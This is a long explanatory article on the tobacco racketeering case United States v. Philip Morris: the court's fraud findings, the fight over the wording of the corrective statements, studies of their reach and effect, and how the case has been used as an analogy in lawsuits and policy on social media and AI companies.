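# United States v. Philip Morris: The Tobacco Racketeering Ruling and Its Corrective Statements as a Model for AI Accountability

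## What did the court find the tobacco companies had done, and what could it order?

*United States v. Philip Morris USA* is a civil lawsuit in which the US government proved that the country's largest cigarette makers had defrauded smokers for about fifty years. Judge Gladys Kessler of the federal district court in Washington, D.C. decided it on August 17, 2006, in a 1,683-page opinion (449 F. Supp. 2d 1). She applied the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, or RICO, which Congress passed in 1970 as part of a law against organised crime. RICO has both criminal and civil parts, but the government used only the civil part, so nobody risked prison. The companies did risk losing a very large sum of money and having a judge control what they told their customers.

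### The suit and the trial

The Justice Department sued eleven defendants on September 22, 1999. Nine were cigarette makers or their parent companies: Philip Morris and its parent (now Altria), R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard, Liggett, American Tobacco and two British American Tobacco companies, one of which Kessler dismissed because her court had no jurisdiction over it. The other two were trade bodies the manufacturers had created, the Council for Tobacco Research and the Tobacco Institute. The government also sought to recover its spending on smokers' medical care. Kessler dismissed those claims in September 2000, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Timeline* of the litigation, but let the RICO claims proceed. In July 2002, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, she denied the companies' demand for a jury, so she alone would decide the facts.

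The trial opened in September 2004 and lasted nine months. It included 84 live witnesses, written testimony from 162 more and almost 14,000 exhibits, according to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that later reviewed it in *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2009).

The RICO case was a federal action that ended in a judge's findings of fraud. People often confuse it with the Master Settlement Agreement of 1998, a separate contract in which cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states and the District of Columbia and to limit their marketing.

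### What the government had to prove

RICO forbids anyone associated with an "enterprise" to conduct its affairs through "a pattern of racketeering activity", or to conspire to do so. Racketeering activity means any offence listed in the statute, and lawyers call each one a predicate act. The Justice Department relied on mail fraud and wire fraud, so it had to prove the elements of fraud as well as those of RICO. Before Kessler could order anything, the department also had to show a reasonable likelihood that the companies would break the law again.

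An enterprise can be any group of people or companies with a common purpose, some organisation and continuity over time, even if it has no legal form. Here the evidence began in 1953, when the presidents of five rival cigarette makers met to plan a response to public alarm about smoking and jointly hired a public relations firm. They agreed that none of them would advertise a filter or a choice of tobacco as making a brand "less likely to cause you-know-what", in the words of the firm's planning memorandum. On January 4, 1954 the manufacturers ran "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. In it they took the position they would hold for more than forty years, that nobody had proved that smoking caused lung cancer and that the subject needed more research. They maintained that position through shared organisations. The Tobacco Institute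 handled publicity, the Council for Tobacco Research paid for "special projects" meant to yield favourable results and witnesses for litigation, and the Center for Indoor Air Research later funded work on secondhand smoke that was meant to look independent.

The companies argued that the statutory definition excludes groups that contain corporations because it refers to groups of "individuals" associated in fact. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument because Congress introduced the definition with "includes", which marks the list as open, while it used "means" for some other definitions in that part of the statute. No federal appeals court had ever adopted the companies' reading.

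A pattern requires at least two predicate acts by each defendant. Every mailing or transmission that furthers a scheme to defraud counts as a separate act, even if it contains no lie. For example, a letter about who will pay for a research project counts if the project serves the scheme. These rules made the pattern fairly easy to prove. The government alleged 148 acts, and Kessler listed 108 as proved, 79 of them based on the companies' own stipulations and admissions.

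Specific intent was harder to prove. It means intending to deceive, as opposed to being careless or honestly mistaken. A corporation has no mind, so the court must look at the officers and employees who made, ordered or approved a statement. Kessler had some direct evidence of individual intent. Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris, denied in a 1971 television interview that cigarettes endangered pregnant women or their infants, although his vice president for research had given him contrary information two years earlier.

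Mostly, though, she inferred intent from a sequence of events. Company research repeatedly established a fact, employees repeatedly accepted it in internal memoranda, and then a chief executive or someone of similar rank publicly denied it. The D.C. Circuit held that a judge may infer from this sequence that the speaker meant to deceive, even without proof that the speaker received the memoranda. Reckless disregard for the truth is also enough.

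In places, Kessler had written as if she could combine what different employees knew and treat the total as the company's intent. The appeals judges doubted this theory but did not rule on it. They upheld her decision because she had also found intent in particular executives. It is unclear how much the theory differs in practice from the inference they approved, since both let a judge start from what people throughout the organisation knew.

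The false statements also had to concern something that would matter to a reasonable buyer. The government did not have to show that anyone believed the denials or bought cigarettes because of them, which spared it from tracing their effect on millions of individual smokers.

To assess the risk of future violations, a court considers whether the past ones formed a pattern, whether they were deliberate, and whether the business offers chances to repeat them. Kessler found that at the time of the trial the companies were still making misleading statements and selling cigarettes to the same public, and that long-serving employees still ran them.

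### From internal memo to public denial: nicotine

The findings on addiction illustrate how the proof worked. In 1963 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson wrote in a confidential memorandum that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1974 a Philip Morris scientist told the company's president that it was "simply not an adequate explanation" to call smoking a habit. In 1981 a Philip Morris executive wrote in an article that "the body builds up a requirement" for cigarettes. Several industry lawyers were dismayed that the article was published, but none disagreed with it. In 1991 researchers at Reynolds wrote that "we are basically in the nicotine business".

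In public, however, the industry compared smoking to ordinary habits and pleasures over the same period. A 1982 Tobacco Institute press release likened the attachment to smoking to that for "tennis, jogging, candy, rock music, Coca-cola, members of the opposite sex and hamburgers". In 1988 the Institute said nobody could show that giving up cigarettes felt any different from giving up another "desired habit". One of its officials said on television in 1994 that there was "no chemical addiction" to nicotine, and talked about news junkies and chocoholics. In 1997 the chief executive of Philip Morris compared cigarettes in testimony to Gummi Bears, which he said he ate and missed but was "certainly not addicted to".

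The companies argued that the dispute was only about the meaning of "addiction." Scientists had changed their definition over the years, as Kessler herself found, and the companies said they had merely kept the older, narrower one. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument. Kessler had found that the companies kept the old definition as part of an effort to hide how hard it is to quit, and some of their representatives had also denied that nicotine caused "dependence," a denial they could not defend by pointing to the definition of addiction. A half-truth is fraud if the speaker intends it to mislead. The court's conclusion seems right on the evidence, because a comparison with hamburgers misstates the difficulty of quitting under any definition of addiction.

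### The other findings, and Liggett

Kessler found that the companies had also falsely denied that smoking and secondhand smoke cause disease, that they designed cigarettes to deliver enough nicotine to sustain addiction, and that they marketed to young people. They had suppressed research and documents to keep all this from the public and out of litigation. They had also sold "light" and "low tar" brands as less harmful while knowing that smokers compensate for the lower nicotine by puffing more often, inhaling more deeply or covering the ventilation holes with their fingers. A 1978 British American Tobacco memorandum stated that "a majority of habitual smokers compensate for changed delivery".

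The government lost on one allegation. It failed to prove that the companies had deliberately held back workable designs for a less hazardous cigarette.

Kessler found that Liggett had also committed racketeering acts, but she made no order against it because it had withdrawn from the conspiracy. It had admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, put disclosures on its packets, restricted its own advertising, and helped federal and state lawyers against the other manufacturers. It also sold discount cigarettes with little conventional advertising, so it had fewer opportunities to offend again.

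### The companies' defence

In Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), the companies argued that the government had not met specific RICO requirements for liability and remedies. On appeal, they added several arguments about the fraud itself.

The companies said their statements on secondhand smoke were good-faith opinions, made before scientists had agreed. Kessler had dated the scientific consensus only to 1986. The D.C. Circuit replied that a company commits fraud if it says what it knows to be false, even if outside scientists have not yet agreed. The industry's own research had pointed to the hazard since the 1970s. In 1980 a Philip Morris scientist reviewed a paper on airway damage in non-smokers and called it "an excellent piece of work which could be very damaging" to the industry.

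The companies also argued that their denials could not have mattered because everyone already knew smoking was dangerous. The judges answered that the legal test is whether the subject is important to a reasonable buyer, and cancer plainly is. The companies said the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, had approved their "light" labels. But the Supreme Court had held in 2008 that the agency never approved such labels, and in any case some "light" brands carried more tar than regular brands from the same company. The companies also invoked the First Amendment, but it does not protect fraud. Kessler had already set aside six alleged acts, all testimony to Congress, because the Constitution protects attempts to influence lawmakers.

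The companies' best argument against any order was the 1998 settlement, which already forbade misrepresentation and required their three shared organisations to dissolve. Kessler found that the companies had begun to evade it almost at once. Two days after the signing, Lorillard's general counsel wrote to three other manufacturers about a plan to reinstate one of the three organisations, the Center for Indoor Air Research. In 2000 Philip Morris started a research programme with the Center's offices, telephone numbers and board.

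### Why the court could not take the profits

The government's largest demand was for $280 billion in disgorgement, an order to give up profits made from wrongdoing. The sum was its estimate of the proceeds from cigarettes sold between 1971 and 2001 to people who had become addicted before they were 21. It counted people as addicted if they smoked at least five cigarettes a day at that age. Kessler ruled in May 2004 that the government could pursue the claim. In February 2005, with the trial still under way, the D.C. Circuit reversed her ruling by two votes to one in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2005).

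The dispute was over the part of RICO that lets a judge in a civil case brought by the government issue orders "to prevent and restrain" violations. Judge David Sentelle, writing for the majority, read that phrase as covering only future violations. The statute's examples fit his reading. A judge may make a defendant sell its interest in the enterprise, restrict the defendant's future activities, or dissolve the enterprise. Each of these limits the defendant's means of committing further violations. The amount of disgorgement, by contrast, depends on past gains, and a court awards it whether or not the defendant is likely to reoffend.

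The government replied that losing the profits makes fraud unattractive and so prevents it. Sentelle thought this argument went too far because, in a phrase he borrowed from an appeals court in New York, it would "allow any remedy that inflicts pain". He also noted that RICO already provided for forfeiture of profits in criminal cases, with proof beyond reasonable doubt, and for triple damages in suits by victims. A civil order for disgorgement would let the government collect much the same money as a criminal forfeiture without the safeguards of a criminal trial. The companies might also have to pay twice for the same wrong, because victims could claim damages too.

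In *United States v. Carson* (1995), the New York court had taken a middle position, suggesting that disgorgement is permissible when the gains are paying for further wrongdoing or are available as capital for it. FindLaw's *A Big Win for Big Tobacco* described a return to that test as the small loss the government might have hoped for. The majority rejected the test. Judge Stephen Williams explained in a separate opinion that money is interchangeable, so any asset could fund a future fraud and the test has no stopping point. The companies' whole net worth was well under the $280 billion the government sought, so a court would have to decide whether to take all of it, and the bondholders' share too, or to spare what the companies had invested in products such as cheese and crackers. Williams preferred orders aimed at conduct: heavy penalties for contempt, fixed in advance, and transparency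 requirements that would expose new violations quickly.

Judge David Tatel dissented. He would not have reached the question, because the companies had raised it only in a footnote in the relevant motion. On the substance, he relied on *Porter v. Warner Holding*, a 1946 Supreme Court decision. Under *Porter*, a court with power to grant injunctions and similar relief keeps the full range of such remedies unless Congress clearly takes some away. The justices had also remarked that people who must return ill-gotten gains are more likely to comply in future. Tatel agreed that a civil RICO order must aim to prevent future violations, but he thought disgorgement could do so and cited the government's expert witnesses.

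So the judges disagreed mainly about whether taking past profits changes a defendant's later behaviour, and less about the purpose of an order. Williams argued that a general rule of taking profits deters people, but that one more award adds almost no deterrence for a defendant who already faces criminal penalties, triple damages and contempt. That is less convincing for these defendants, because the government was not seeking criminal penalties against them in this case. Sentelle's argument from the text is stronger, because the statute in *Porter* let judges issue orders "enforcing compliance" and had no equivalent of "prevent and restrain".

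The Supreme Court declined to intervene in October 2005. By then, the government was seeking money for a programme to help smokers quit. Its expert had recommended $130 billion over 25 years. During closing arguments on June 8, 2005, the government asked Kessler for $10 billion over five years, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

### What Kessler ordered

The court's orders were modest compared with its findings. The section on remedies took up only 20 of the opinion's 1,683 pages, according to FindLaw's *A Judge Accepts a Claim Paralleling the Mafia and the Tobacco Industry*. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* called the sanctions minor and reported Kessler's regret that the appeals court had limited what she could order.

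She issued an injunction, a court order enforceable as contempt, against seven of the manufacturers and parent companies. Apart from publishing corrective statements, factual texts to counter their earlier claims, they had to:

- commit no more racketeering acts relating to cigarettes, and make no material false or misleading statement about them to the US public;
- stop using any express or implied health message for a brand, including "light" and "low tar";
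- keep the internal documents they had disclosed in smoking litigation open to the public, for 15 years by the account of Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*, an online legal database;
- give the government their detailed marketing data for ten years;
- stay out of the three shared organisations and not rebuild them in another form;
- sell their cigarette brands and formulas only to buyers who were under the same order or would use them solely abroad.

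CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks* reported that the companies also had to pay the government's legal costs. Kessler refused to order the programme to help smokers quit, a public education campaign or a plan to reduce youth smoking, or to appoint a monitor with power to investigate and restructure the companies. She also declined to make the companies publish all the health and safety information in their files.

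### What survived the appeal

All the defendants except Liggett appealed, and the government cross-appealed for the remedies it had not won. On May 22, 2009, three judges unanimously upheld the finding of fraud against the manufacturers. They dismissed the case against the two trade bodies, which no longer existed and could not offend again. An appeals court may overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only if they are clearly wrong, and the panel remarked that it might not have reached all the same conclusions. It did not examine the youth-marketing acts, because no part of the order depended on them.

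The D.C. Circuit rejected the companies' argument that a ban on false statements about cigarettes was too vague to obey, because Kessler's 4,088 findings of fact made her meaning clear enough. It sent four matters back to her. She had to decide whether the holding company left over from Brown & Williamson still controlled any tobacco business, and which subsidiaries the order could bind. She also had to exempt overseas marketing with no substantial effect in the United States from the ban on health descriptors, and reconsider displays of the corrective statements in shops, because shopkeepers had not been parties to the case.

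The government lost its cross-appeal. The judges held that a RICO order may prevent future violations but may not repair the future effects of past ones, and a smoker's continuing addiction is an effect of the old fraud. They rejected the monitor because a judge cannot give an outsider the powers of an investigator and prosecutor. Both sides then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. It refused on June 28, 2010, and Kessler could begin to put her order into effect.

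## What did the corrective statements say, and what effect did they have?

Kessler's 2006 order named five topics on which the companies had to publish corrections, but it left the wording for later. The parties argued over that wording for more than a decade. The final text, which appears in Kessler's opinion of June 2017, has 18 factual points divided among five statements:

- the health effects of smoking ("Smoking kills, on average, 1,200 Americans. Every day.");
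- the addictiveness of smoking and nicotine ("It's not easy to quit.");
- "low tar" and "light" cigarettes, which are as harmful as regular ones ("There is no safe cigarette.");
- the design of cigarettes to deliver more nicotine (the companies "intentionally designed cigarettes to make them more addictive");
- the health effects of secondhand smoke, which kills over 38,000 Americans a year.

Each of the five statements opens with a sentence naming four companies (Philip Morris USA, its parent Altria, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard) and saying that a federal court ordered them to publish it. None mentions that the court found fraud, and none urges smokers to quit.

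### Why the courts allowed them

A civil RICO order may only "prevent and restrain" future violations, so the government had to explain how publishing health facts would do that. In 2009, the D.C. Circuit accepted that a company required to tell the public the truth about cigarettes is "impaired in making false and misleading assurances" about them, because its denials would contradict its own notices. The court did not adopt the government's broader argument that smokers still held false beliefs that needed correcting. As a result, every sentence in the statements later had to hinder future lies.

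The companies also objected under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. US courts have two main tests for government rules on commercial speech. The stricter test, from *Central Hudson* (1980), requires the government to show, usually with evidence, that its rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. The more lenient test, from *Zauderer* (1985), lets the government make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. In 2009 the D.C. Circuit chose the *Zauderer* test.

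Kessler applied that test when she wrote the full text in 2012. The companies argued that her wording was too emotional and controversial to count as factual, citing a D.C. Circuit ruling from earlier that year that rejected the government's graphic warning images for cigarette packs. As the law professor Rebecca Tushnet describes it, Kessler answered that the images were meant to provoke emotion and could be misread, whereas the statements were plain sentences, each based on a finding from the trial. A fact does not become controversial, she reasoned, because the losing party disputes it. In her view, the statements would burden the companies' speech only as intended, by making it harder for them to deny what they had just published.

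Kessler rejected the companies' own drafts for a similar reason. Their drafts on secondhand smoke attributed the claim that it is dangerous to the Surgeon General or to "public health officials". She thought this presented settled science as opinion and would let the companies resume their denials once the two-year publication period ended.

In 2017 the companies again asked for the stricter test, citing a newer decision that they read as limiting *Zauderer* to advertising and point-of-sale labels. The D.C. Circuit held that one panel of judges cannot reopen a question that another has settled in the same case, and that the statements passed the lenient test. Because the judges did not reconsider which test was right, the ruling is weaker support for orders against other companies than it may look.

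### The fight over the opening sentence

Most of the delay after 2012 came from the preamble, the short introduction to each statement. The preamble went through three versions, and the description of the "light" cigarettes topic changed with it.

| Version | Preamble | Topic of the statement on "light" cigarettes |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | "A Federal Court has ruled that" the companies "deliberately deceived the American public about" the topic, and has ordered this statement. "Here is the truth" | "falsely selling and advertising low tar and light cigarettes as less harmful" than regular ones |
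| 2016 | "A Federal Court has ordered" the companies "to make this statement about" the topic. "Here is the truth" | "selling and advertising low tar and light cigarettes as less harmful" than regular ones |
| 2017 | "A Federal Court has ordered" the companies "to make this statement about" the topic | "low tar and light cigarettes being as harmful as regular cigarettes" |

The government had supported the 2012 version with a 500-page expert report by Kelly Blake, who concluded that such a preamble would help protect consumers against later misinformation. The D.C. Circuit struck out the preamble in May 2015. Judge Tatel wrote for the court that the preamble revealed only what the companies had done, unlike the factual points, which revealed the truth about cigarettes. He conceded that the preamble might be the best way to cure misconceptions and might have been proper in a case brought by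 the Federal Trade Commission. But a RICO order has to restrain the violator, which is a different aim from informing or protecting consumers.

Kessler had also suggested that the companies would be less likely to lie again if the public knew they had lied before. Tatel treated this as general deterrence, which the court had ruled out when it refused to take the companies' profits. He had dissented from that decision but was now bound by it. The Washington Legal Foundation welcomed the result in its *United States v. Philip Morris USA*. It had filed a brief arguing that federal law does not require businesses "to brand themselves as liars".

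The court's distinction is weak. The health facts, too, restrain the companies largely by making a later denial harder to believe, and a reader who knows about the earlier fraud would be even more sceptical. But the distinction does follow from the court's earlier reading of RICO, and the government never tried to prove that the preamble would make fraud unprofitable.

Two sentences about the companies' conduct survived, both stating that the companies "intentionally designed" cigarettes to be addictive. This was the most accusatory language in the final text, and the companies challenged it on the same grounds they had used against the preamble. It stayed partly because Kessler had announced the topic in her 2006 order, the companies had not specifically challenged it in their first appeal, and the D.C. Circuit had approved it in 2009.

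The companies' smaller complaints mostly failed. They argued that the statement on "light" cigarettes was pointless because a 2009 statute had banned the word. The judges answered that customers knew the same cigarettes were still on sale, because notes Altria put on the last packs of Marlboro Lights told them to ask for "Marlboro in the gold pack". The companies also disputed the claim that smokers of light cigarettes inhale essentially the same amount of tar and nicotine. Kessler had found that over 95% of smokers compensate for lower nicotine, so the claim stayed, apart from a corrected typo.

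In the second version, the government removed the court's finding of deception and said only that the court had ordered the statements. The companies responded with a 40-page brief that rewrote much of the text the appeals court had already approved. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc., et al* (2016), Kessler called this "ridiculous" and an attempt to stall, and accepted the government's version that February.

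The companies appealed again, and in April 2017 the D.C. Circuit removed "Here is the truth". The judges thought those words, next to the mention of a court order, suggested past misconduct. They let the reference to the court stay because several of the companies had earlier proposed similar wording. They also rejected the topic line on "light" cigarettes because it implied that the companies had sold them as less harmful, although Kessler had found that they had. The judges offered three replacements for the line, and she picked the one she considered easiest to understand.

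The 2015 ruling weakened the statements most, because it removed the only words from which readers would have learned that a court had found the companies lied on purpose. The 2017 ruling removed a four-word tagline and delayed the statements by 14 months. It kept the attribution to a federal court, which at least shows readers that the companies are not volunteering the information. The judges believed their edit removed "any inference of past misconduct". That seems doubtful, since many readers will assume that a court had some reason for its order.

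### Publication, eleven to seventeen years late

| Channel | Dates | Time from the 2006 order to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | November 2017 to March 2018 | 11 years 3 months |
| Television | November 2017 to November 2018 | 11 years 3 months |
| Company websites | from June 2018 | 11 years 10 months |
| Package inserts | from November 2018 | 12 years 3 months |
| Signs in shops | October 2023 to June 2025 | 17 years 1 month |

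The first appeal, including the request to the Supreme Court, took almost four years, and settling the wording took another seven. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Tobacco Companies to Begin Issuing Court-Ordered Statements in Tobacco Racketeering Suit* (2017) attributed the delay to the repeated appeals.

The parties agreed in October 2017 on how the statements would run in newspapers and on television, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc., et al* (2017). The companies bought full pages in the Sunday editions of more than 50 newspapers, with one statement per page, and ran the same text in the papers' online editions. Their television spots ran five times a week on the major networks. The statements had to appear in English and Spanish.

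Kessler had picked these media in 2006 because the companies had used them to spread their false claims. By 2012 she acknowledged that the media the companies used had changed dramatically. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Twitter Posts About Court-Ordered, Tobacco-Related Corrective Statements* (Kelley, Brown and colleagues, 2019) reported that newspaper readership had dropped by about 36% since the 2006 judgment, and that 61% of adults under 30 used streaming services over traditional television. The court did not include social media in its list.

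### How many people saw them

Two studies used the Health Information National Trends Survey, a large National Cancer Institute survey of American adults. The first, *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* (Chido-Amajuoyi, Yu and colleagues, 2019), analysed answers from 3,484 people between January and May 2018. It found that 40.6% remembered seeing the messages in newspapers or on television in the past six months, as did 50.5% of current smokers. By comparison, the first federally funded campaign, Tips from Former Smokers, had reached almost 80% of smokers in three months.

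The share was lowest among people with no education beyond high school, at 34.5%. It was somewhat lower among adults under 35 and people on low incomes, but only education and smoking status made a statistically clear difference after adjustment for other characteristics. Chido-Amajuoyi and colleagues reported that exposure rose as the campaign went on, reaching 78.3% among smokers who replied in April or May. But only 48 smokers replied that late, and the share in the whole sample fell in March before it rose, so the trend is uncertain.

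The second study covers early 2019, after the newspaper and television campaigns had ended and the companies had added the websites and package inserts. *Association of Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements With Intentions* (Chido-Amajuoyi, Agaku and colleagues, 2020) found that 45.8% of 5,309 adults remembered seeing a message in the past year. Among smokers, the share had risen to 66.8%. The inserts may explain this rise, since normally only people handling a pack would see them, but the survey did not ask where people had seen the messages.

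The decline of newspapers and broadcast television probably reduced the reach of the statements, but the surveys do not show by how much. Young adults had the lowest share of any age group in 2018 but the highest in 2019, at 49.5%, though the estimates for them were imprecise in both years. If old media were the main obstacle, young adults would probably have lagged in both years.

Only about three in ten people approached took part in each survey. Both surveys also relied on respondents' memory, so somebody who saw a news report about the court order could easily have answered yes.

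### Did they change what smokers did?

The 2019 survey included 610 current smokers. Of those who had seen none of the statements, 53.0% were seriously considering quitting within six months, compared with 55.6% of those who had seen one and 65.8% of those who had seen several. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, the odds of intending to quit were 2.19 times as high among smokers who had seen several statements as among those who had seen none. The 95% confidence interval is 1.10 to 4.34, so the true association could be very small or very large. The association appeared among daily smokers but not occasional smokers.

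Chido-Amajuoyi and colleagues found no association between seeing the statements and trying to quit. About 57% of smokers who had seen none of the statements had stopped smoking for at least a day in the past year, compared with 60% of those who had seen several, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Neither result establishes cause. Respondents were surveyed only once, so the data cannot show whether the statements made smokers think about quitting or whether smokers already thinking about it paid more attention to the statements. The finding on quit attempts is also hard to interpret because some attempts in the past year will have come before the person saw any statement, and the analysis of current smokers excluded anyone who had successfully quit. The study includes an estimate that, if all smokers saw several messages, almost four million could have an intention to quit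 associated with seeing them. That figure would describe an effect only if the association were causal, and its margin of error runs from about half a million to seven million.

The legal purpose of the statements was to stop the companies from lying again, which the two surveys did not measure. Kessler wrote in her 2012 opinion that RICO would not authorise getting smokers to quit as a goal.

### Would stronger wording have worked better?

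Some research suggests that the lost preamble mattered. *The RICO Verdict and Corrective Statements* (Matheny, Stevens and colleagues, 2019) reviewed earlier studies of draft versions. In one study, a direct admission that the companies had misled people about nicotine produced especially negative feelings towards the companies. Another suggested that one proposed version might fail to correct misinformation without stories about the companies' motives and duplicity. Chido-Amajuoyi and colleagues recommended adding testimony from former smokers and statements about the industry's deception, citing an experiment on enhanced messages by Lee, Sanders-Jackson and Tan.

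In May 2017, six months before the companies published the statements, Matheny and colleagues randomly assigned 2,010 adults to answer questions about tobacco policy either before or after reading all five. Random assignment means the comparison can show cause, unlike the national surveys. But participants also read ten findings from the case, including that the companies had committed fraud and were likely to continue. The experiment therefore tested a text closer to the 2012 version than to what the companies published.

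The effects were small. Reading the material made no significant difference to overall scores for attitudes to the industry's influence on lawmakers or for support for 12 tobacco policies. On individual questions, 24% of those who had read it agreed that lawmakers should trust tobacco companies as much as other companies, compared with 32% of those who had not. Readers also had less trust in tobacco lobbyists and gave slightly more support to graphic warning labels and to signs advertising a telephone line for quitting. With 19 questions tested, a few such differences could arise by chance, though this is unlikely for the difference in whether lawmakers should trust tobacco companies. Most people in both groups already distrusted the industry, which left little room for change. Testing a single reading also cannot show what a year of repeated advertisements might do.

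Public attention to the statements was brief. Kelley and colleagues found 5,167 Twitter posts about them between November 2017 and late March 2018, which is few for a national campaign. Almost half appeared on the day of publication, and another quarter in the week before. In a random sample of 456 original posts, 59% were neutral and 33% supportive, and nearly all linked to further information. Posts by public health organisations drew about half of the retweets, so much of the conversation came from groups already campaigning on the issue. The data do not show who read the posts or whether they changed anyone's mind.

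### The signs in shops

The companies resisted the shop signs for 16 years, until the parties negotiated an agreement that the court put into effect in December 2022. According to Tobacco Control Laws, the agreement covered nearly 200,000 shops for 21 months. *Starting July 1, Tobacco Companies Must Post Signs About Health Risks*, from the American Cancer Society's lobbying arm, ACS CAN, put the number at about 220,000 and said the signs would go up between July and September 2023. The companies had to hire an auditor and set up a public tip line. According to Counter Tobacco's *Retailers Required to Post Tobacco Industry "Corrective Statements"*, a shop that repeatedly broke the rules might have to put up a second sign or pay a fine to the tobacco company.

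*Inequities in the compliance of court-ordered point-of-sale tobacco industry corrective statements, USA* (2026) pooled the auditors' data from 33,977 visits to 29,131 shops nationwide and put compliance at 80.4%. The odds of a major breach were 2.21 times as high in neighbourhoods with the largest share of Black residents as in those with the smallest. Compliance also varied with household income and the share of Hispanic residents. The overall rate may understate compliance across all shops, because the auditors deliberately revisited offenders. In the last audit period, for example, FTI's *In-Person Audit Period 4 Report* (2025) lists 911 shops chosen because they had failed the previous audit, alongside a representative sample of 6,000.

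A regional study, *Examining the implementation of court-ordered cigarette 'corrective statements'* (2026), found more signs in place. Researchers visited 627 randomly chosen shops in New York City and New Jersey between October 2024 and May 2025, and 92.2% of the shops displayed a sign. The rate was 97.2% in chain convenience stores but 84% in smoke and vape shops. It was 88.6% in areas with the most Black residents and 96.4% in areas with the fewest. Only 6.1% of the signs were obstructed.

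Both studies measured whether shops put up the signs, not whether customers read them. Find Trial's *Court-ordered tobacco health warning signs in stores* describes a federally funded Rutgers University project to find out whether the signs reached shoppers and changed their beliefs or smoking.

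## How has the tobacco case been used against technology and AI companies?

In June 2025, a group of scholars advising California's governor published a report on AI that cited the tobacco industry as a warning. State officials, trial lawyers and journalists have also compared technology companies with cigarette makers, first over social media and then over chatbots. These comparisons usually refer to the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement or to smokers' injury suits. Kessler's RICO ruling and its corrective statements seem to play little part in the debate about AI.

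### Which tobacco litigation people have in mind

Sometimes the comparison is only about money. The DC Attorney General's *Meta Will Pay Up to $17.1 Billion for Exploiting Kids* (2026), which announces a settlement with the owner of Facebook and Instagram, describes the tobacco settlements of the 1990s as the only larger ones that states have won under consumer-protection law.

Trial lawyers have borrowed from the tobacco injury suits. A 20-year-old Californian, Kaley G.M., accused Meta and YouTube of deliberately hooking her on their platforms as a child while knowing they could harm her mental health. Her lawyers took their approach from the "Big Tobacco playbook", according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*, and more than 1,600 suits make similar claims. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial.

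*The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) extended the comparison to AI. The chatbot company Character.AI had settled claims against it, Florida had just sued OpenAI, and courts had refused to apply Section 230 to chatbots. This federal law shields websites from liability for what their users post. Stan argued that AI companies have fewer defences than social media companies had. That is plausible for Section 230, since a developer cannot easily treat its own chatbot's answers as somebody else's posts, but the plaintiffs still have to prove deception or harm.

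Most people who retell the RICO ruling work in tobacco control. The American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*, for example, presents ten of the worst facts about the companies from Kessler's opinion. One likely reason the ruling is not used more widely is that many of the current suits against technology companies come from the states, which won the 1998 settlement, while the federal Justice Department brought the RICO case.

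### Tobacco in California's AI policy

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) contains the most developed use of the comparison, with tobacco as one of its historical case studies. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked in September 2024 for advice on governing generative AI. The report sets out principles for the most capable models without endorsing or opposing any bill.

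The argument is about companies that, like cigarette makers in the 1950s, know more than anyone else about the risks of their products and have no duty to disclose them. The first federal warning, in 1966, was a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for that line and against stronger warnings, such as the skull and crossbones that a South Dakota bill would have put on cigarette packs. Weaker federal rules then overrode the states' efforts.

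Bommasani and colleagues infer that AI developers should share their internal risk assessments and research with policymakers and outside experts. They think disclosure is not enough, because the tobacco companies distorted public understanding even when good evidence was available, so someone independent has to check developers' claims. Their proposals include outside evaluation of models, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents. They also appeal to developers' self-interest. They argue that lawsuits are predictable when a new product injures people and its maker has kept its safety practices secret, and that a developer with verified practices would be less exposed to them.

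Unlike the trial lawyers' use of the tobacco example, this is an argument for rules that would make a long fraud, and the litigation that follows it, less likely.

In this account, the legal reckoning is the 1998 settlement, which required the companies to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion in its first 25 years. The RICO ruling does not appear, although Kessler's findings on the gap between the companies' internal research and their public denials would support the argument better.

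Bommasani and colleagues also believe that stronger warnings in the 1960s would have changed smoking behaviour more. The surveys of the corrective statements cannot show whether this is true, because the statements appeared half a century later, when nearly all Americans must have known that smoking was dangerous.

The California group limits the analogy in several ways. It does not suggest that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies. Many AI companies have called for transparency, and many have published safety frameworks with thresholds that are supposed to trigger protective action, though whether they will follow them is not yet clear. Smokers can also cut their own risk substantially by quitting, while nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole. A country can regulate its own cigarette market, but computing technology crosses borders easily. These differences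 are good reasons to doubt that AI will repeat the history of tobacco, but they matter less to whether a particular company misled its customers.

### The earlier attempt with fossil fuels

Before anyone turned to AI, campaigners tried to apply the RICO model to oil companies, whose conduct closely resembled that of the cigarette makers. Bommasani and colleagues describe a 1968 report, commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute, that warned of melting ice caps and rising seas, and later work in which ExxonMobil's own researchers modelled global warming fairly accurately. In public, the industry emphasised uncertainty. In 2015 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse suggested that the Justice Department consider a suit like the one against the cigarette makers, but the department never filed one. A group of municipalities in Puerto Rico filed a RICO suit in 2022, which a federal judge dismissed in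 2025 as filed too late. The tobacco model therefore requires a plaintiff with the power and the will to sue in time, as well as incriminating documents.

### Meta and the states

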